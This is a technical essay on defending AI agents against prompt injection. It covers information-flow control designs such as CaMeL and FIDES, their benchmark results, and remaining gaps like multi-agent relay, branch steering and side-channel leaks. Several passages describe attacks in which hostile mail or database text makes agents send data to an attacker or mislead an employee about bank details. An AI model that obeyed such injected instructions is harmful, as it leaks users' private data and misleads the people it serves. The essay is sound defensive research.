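Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the example of an employee who asks an agent to summarise recent mails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the mails contains hostile instructions. The protection works in four steps:

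1. The software labels each piece of data. One label records whether the source is trusted, and another lists who may read the data. The employee's request is trusted, but a mail from outside is not.
2. It combines the labels whenever data is combined. A summary is untrusted if any of its sources is. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.
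3. It checks the labels before each tool call. An action with consequences may depend only on trusted data, or data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. Some tools have to meet both conditions.
4. It blocks a call that fails the check or asks a person to approve it.

This is taint analysis performed while the agent runs. By default, the software gives a model's reply the combined labels of everything the model has read. This default rests on the worst-case assumption that any word of the input could have affected any word of the output, which is the same assumption as giving the step a probability of one.

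Once the model reads one untrusted mail, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, so the agent can read the mails but can no longer send the summary. Most solutions now build on the design Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's summary goes into a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading it.

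### How CaMeL and FIDES work

The two-model design still lets an attacker change the data that a correct plan uses. Willison recounts an example from the Google DeepMind researchers who built CaMeL. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces the address, the quarantined model extracts the false one, and the document goes to the attacker.

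CaMeL prevents this by having the privileged model write the whole plan as a short program before anything reads the notes. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the source of each value. The address came from the notes, so it is untrusted. If the rule for sending mail requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops and prompts the user.

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted results in variables but lets the planning model open one when it cannot continue otherwise. Opening a variable makes the model's later decisions untrusted, which restricts what it may do. Instead of opening a variable, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can falsify the answer, but a yes or no is too short to carry new instructions.

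### Security results and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated workplaces. An unprotected agent carried out 152 genuine injections. FIDES carried out none with its rules switched on and 21 with them switched off, so hiding text from the planner is not enough when the planner can still open it.

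The zero depends partly on how the researchers labeled the fields. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An operator doesn't know which fields future attacks will use and could label a dangerous one as trusted, which would reopen the path.

The rules also prevented agents from finishing legitimate work:

| Workplace | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | Completed with no rules | Simple agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
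|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 44% | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 43% | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four workplaces, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for the simple agent with rules. The loss was large in banking because tasks there often require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid. The mail assistant most resembles the office workspace, where the loss was smaller.

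Many other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so the losses from poor planning have probably shrunk, but a better model still can't complete the tasks that the rules are meant to block.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%, although the GPT-4o results above include larger drops. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a protected agent working alone against an unprotected one that never has to ask permission, while many real products require a person to approve every consequential action.

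PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by giving the planner the rules, so that it can look for a permitted route. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human help and FIDES 50.1%, compared with 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every such action. PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to vouch for a document once. If a harmless email lists ten jobs to do, the employee approves the email instead of ten separate actions.

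### Gaps found in 2026

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL can protect every agent in a group and still fail to protect the group as a whole. They asked three agents to fetch job applicants' details from a database and send a summary to a colleague, Julie. A hostile instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated that request as its user's instructions. The third agent sent the details to both Julie and the attacker.

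The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, keeps trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate channels when one agent calls another. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The demonstration shows that CaMeL on each agent leaves a route open, and an attacker can look for it even though few benchmark attacks succeeded. A team that assumes the model is compromised should count this step as open until it separates the channels. Agents complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss is modest for the strongest models.

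An attacker can also steer an agent into a dangerous branch of its own plan, for example with a fake button on a web page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. Separating planning from reading doesn't prevent it, because the attacker adds no instructions.

Data can also leak through a program's choice of branch. If a program sends a harmless message only when a secret answer is yes, anyone who sees that no message arrived learns that the answer is no. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent such leaks, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a case where CaMeL fails to label the data because the program never enters the relevant branch. One yes or no reveals little, but a plan that runs many such tests could reveal a password.

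CaMeL's rules are also limited to a single moment in a run. *CaMeLoT* (2026) addresses this by adding temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session is a simple example, because the software has to compare a call with earlier ones.

### When every path is open

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that agents already in use at companies often have all three parts of the trifecta.

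Suppose a general assistant reads four kinds of untrusted content, has access to five private data stores and can send data out in six ways. If the model is assumed compromised, the assistant has 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 open paths. Closing one of the six ways out removes 20 paths, but the attacker can use another. No single repair prevents a leak, so all 15 findings tie in the ranking.

The tie arises because the analysis treats every leak as the same outcome. If the team makes the loss of each store a separate outcome, cutting off a store prevents one of them. The team can then start with payroll records and leave the canteen menu until last. This ranking uses the harm each leak would do, which doesn't depend on how often the model obeys hostile text. It also suggests splitting the assistant into several smaller ones, each with access to one store.

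### Allowed destinations that pass data on

An operator that allows only approved destinations has not necessarily closed O. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service to forward data elsewhere, and the GitHub attack published its data on the same site the developer was using. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which an injected prompt can send sensitive data in a plausible email because the system permits outgoing mail.

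The graph therefore has to continue past the approved address to whoever can read the data next. Labels that list permitted readers help, because they treat a public repository as readable by everyone, but the lists can be wrong. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, while noting that someone may have shared it more widely. An operator that cannot establish who can read data at a destination should treat that destination as public.

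### Harm in the answer itself

A hostile mail can also do damage without any tool call. For example, it could make the mail assistant tell a finance employee that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the employee would then pay the attacker. No document would leave the company, and removing S and O would not prevent the payment.

Meta says the Rule of Two does not cover misinformation in an agent's response. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless in their tests and do not count attacks that only alter text. Their design could check replies too, but blocking every answer based on outside mail would make a mail assistant useless.

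The analyst can instead add the employee to the graph as the next step. If the assistant's answer is always under the attacker's control, the repair has to come after that answer. The payment software could accept bank details only from the company's supplier register, and changes to the register could require a call to a known phone number. The assistant could also show the original mail beside its summary, but this repair is weaker because it depends on the employee reading the mail.

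### Tasks that need the forbidden combination

Some useful tasks need untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out. For example, when a supplier writes to ask for a copy of its contract, the assistant has to read the message, find the contract and reply. The operator would have to give up this task under the trifecta, but the Rule of Two allows it if a person approves the reply.

Information-flow control can sometimes let an assistant send out a document after reading an untrusted email. If a supplier is a permitted reader of its own contract, the assistant may send the supplier that contract. A hostile email that asks for a competitor's contract fails the permitted-reader check. Paying the supplier's invoice is harder to allow, because a payment needs a trusted decision and the invoice came from outside.

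The remaining protection, human approval, has the same weakness as the checking model. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that a person would stop a malicious action, but they also warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. If an analyst sets the probability of a mistake to one for the model and zero for the employee, the ranking still depends on an uncertain step, which is now the employee's decision. The graph should therefore include approval as a protection that sometimes fails. Approval is probably more reliable when the agent asks for it less often.

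The remaining option is to narrow the task. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An assistant that can only fill in a fixed reply form is safer than one that can write to anybody, but it is more like the ordinary software it was meant to replace.

### Using measured rates to break ties

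Once the operator has closed every path it can, the worst-case ranking gives no further guidance on the rest. It would rate a model that obeys 2% of hostile emails as just as bad as one that obeys 90%, even though the choice between them affects how many leaks the operator should expect, how hard an attacker has to work and how many failed attempts might reveal the attack. This is a good reason to bring back measured rates, but only to order findings that the worst-case ranking leaves tied.

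The objection is that rates, once included in the calculation, tend to determine the ranking. Suppose a filter that halves I1 takes one day to install, and restricting outside addresses takes eight. The filter removes 35% of the measured risk per day of work, while the restriction removes 12.5%. A team that ranks by this ratio installs the filter first and may keep finding similar quick improvements, in which case O stays open and an attacker with enough attempts still gets the document.

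Using attack success rates to break a tie can also be worse than choosing at random, because attackers adapt to defences. Tests with adaptive attacks have reversed the order of two models, so a team that trusted the original order would have ranked them wrongly.

Ranking in two strict stages answers the objection about quick improvements. The team first ranks the repairs that still work when the model is compromised, and only then compares rates, so the filter can never move ahead of O, however easy it is to install. Misleading rates are harder to guard against, so the team should use only results from attackers who adapt to the system. It should also keep I1 on the list of open findings after installing the filter.
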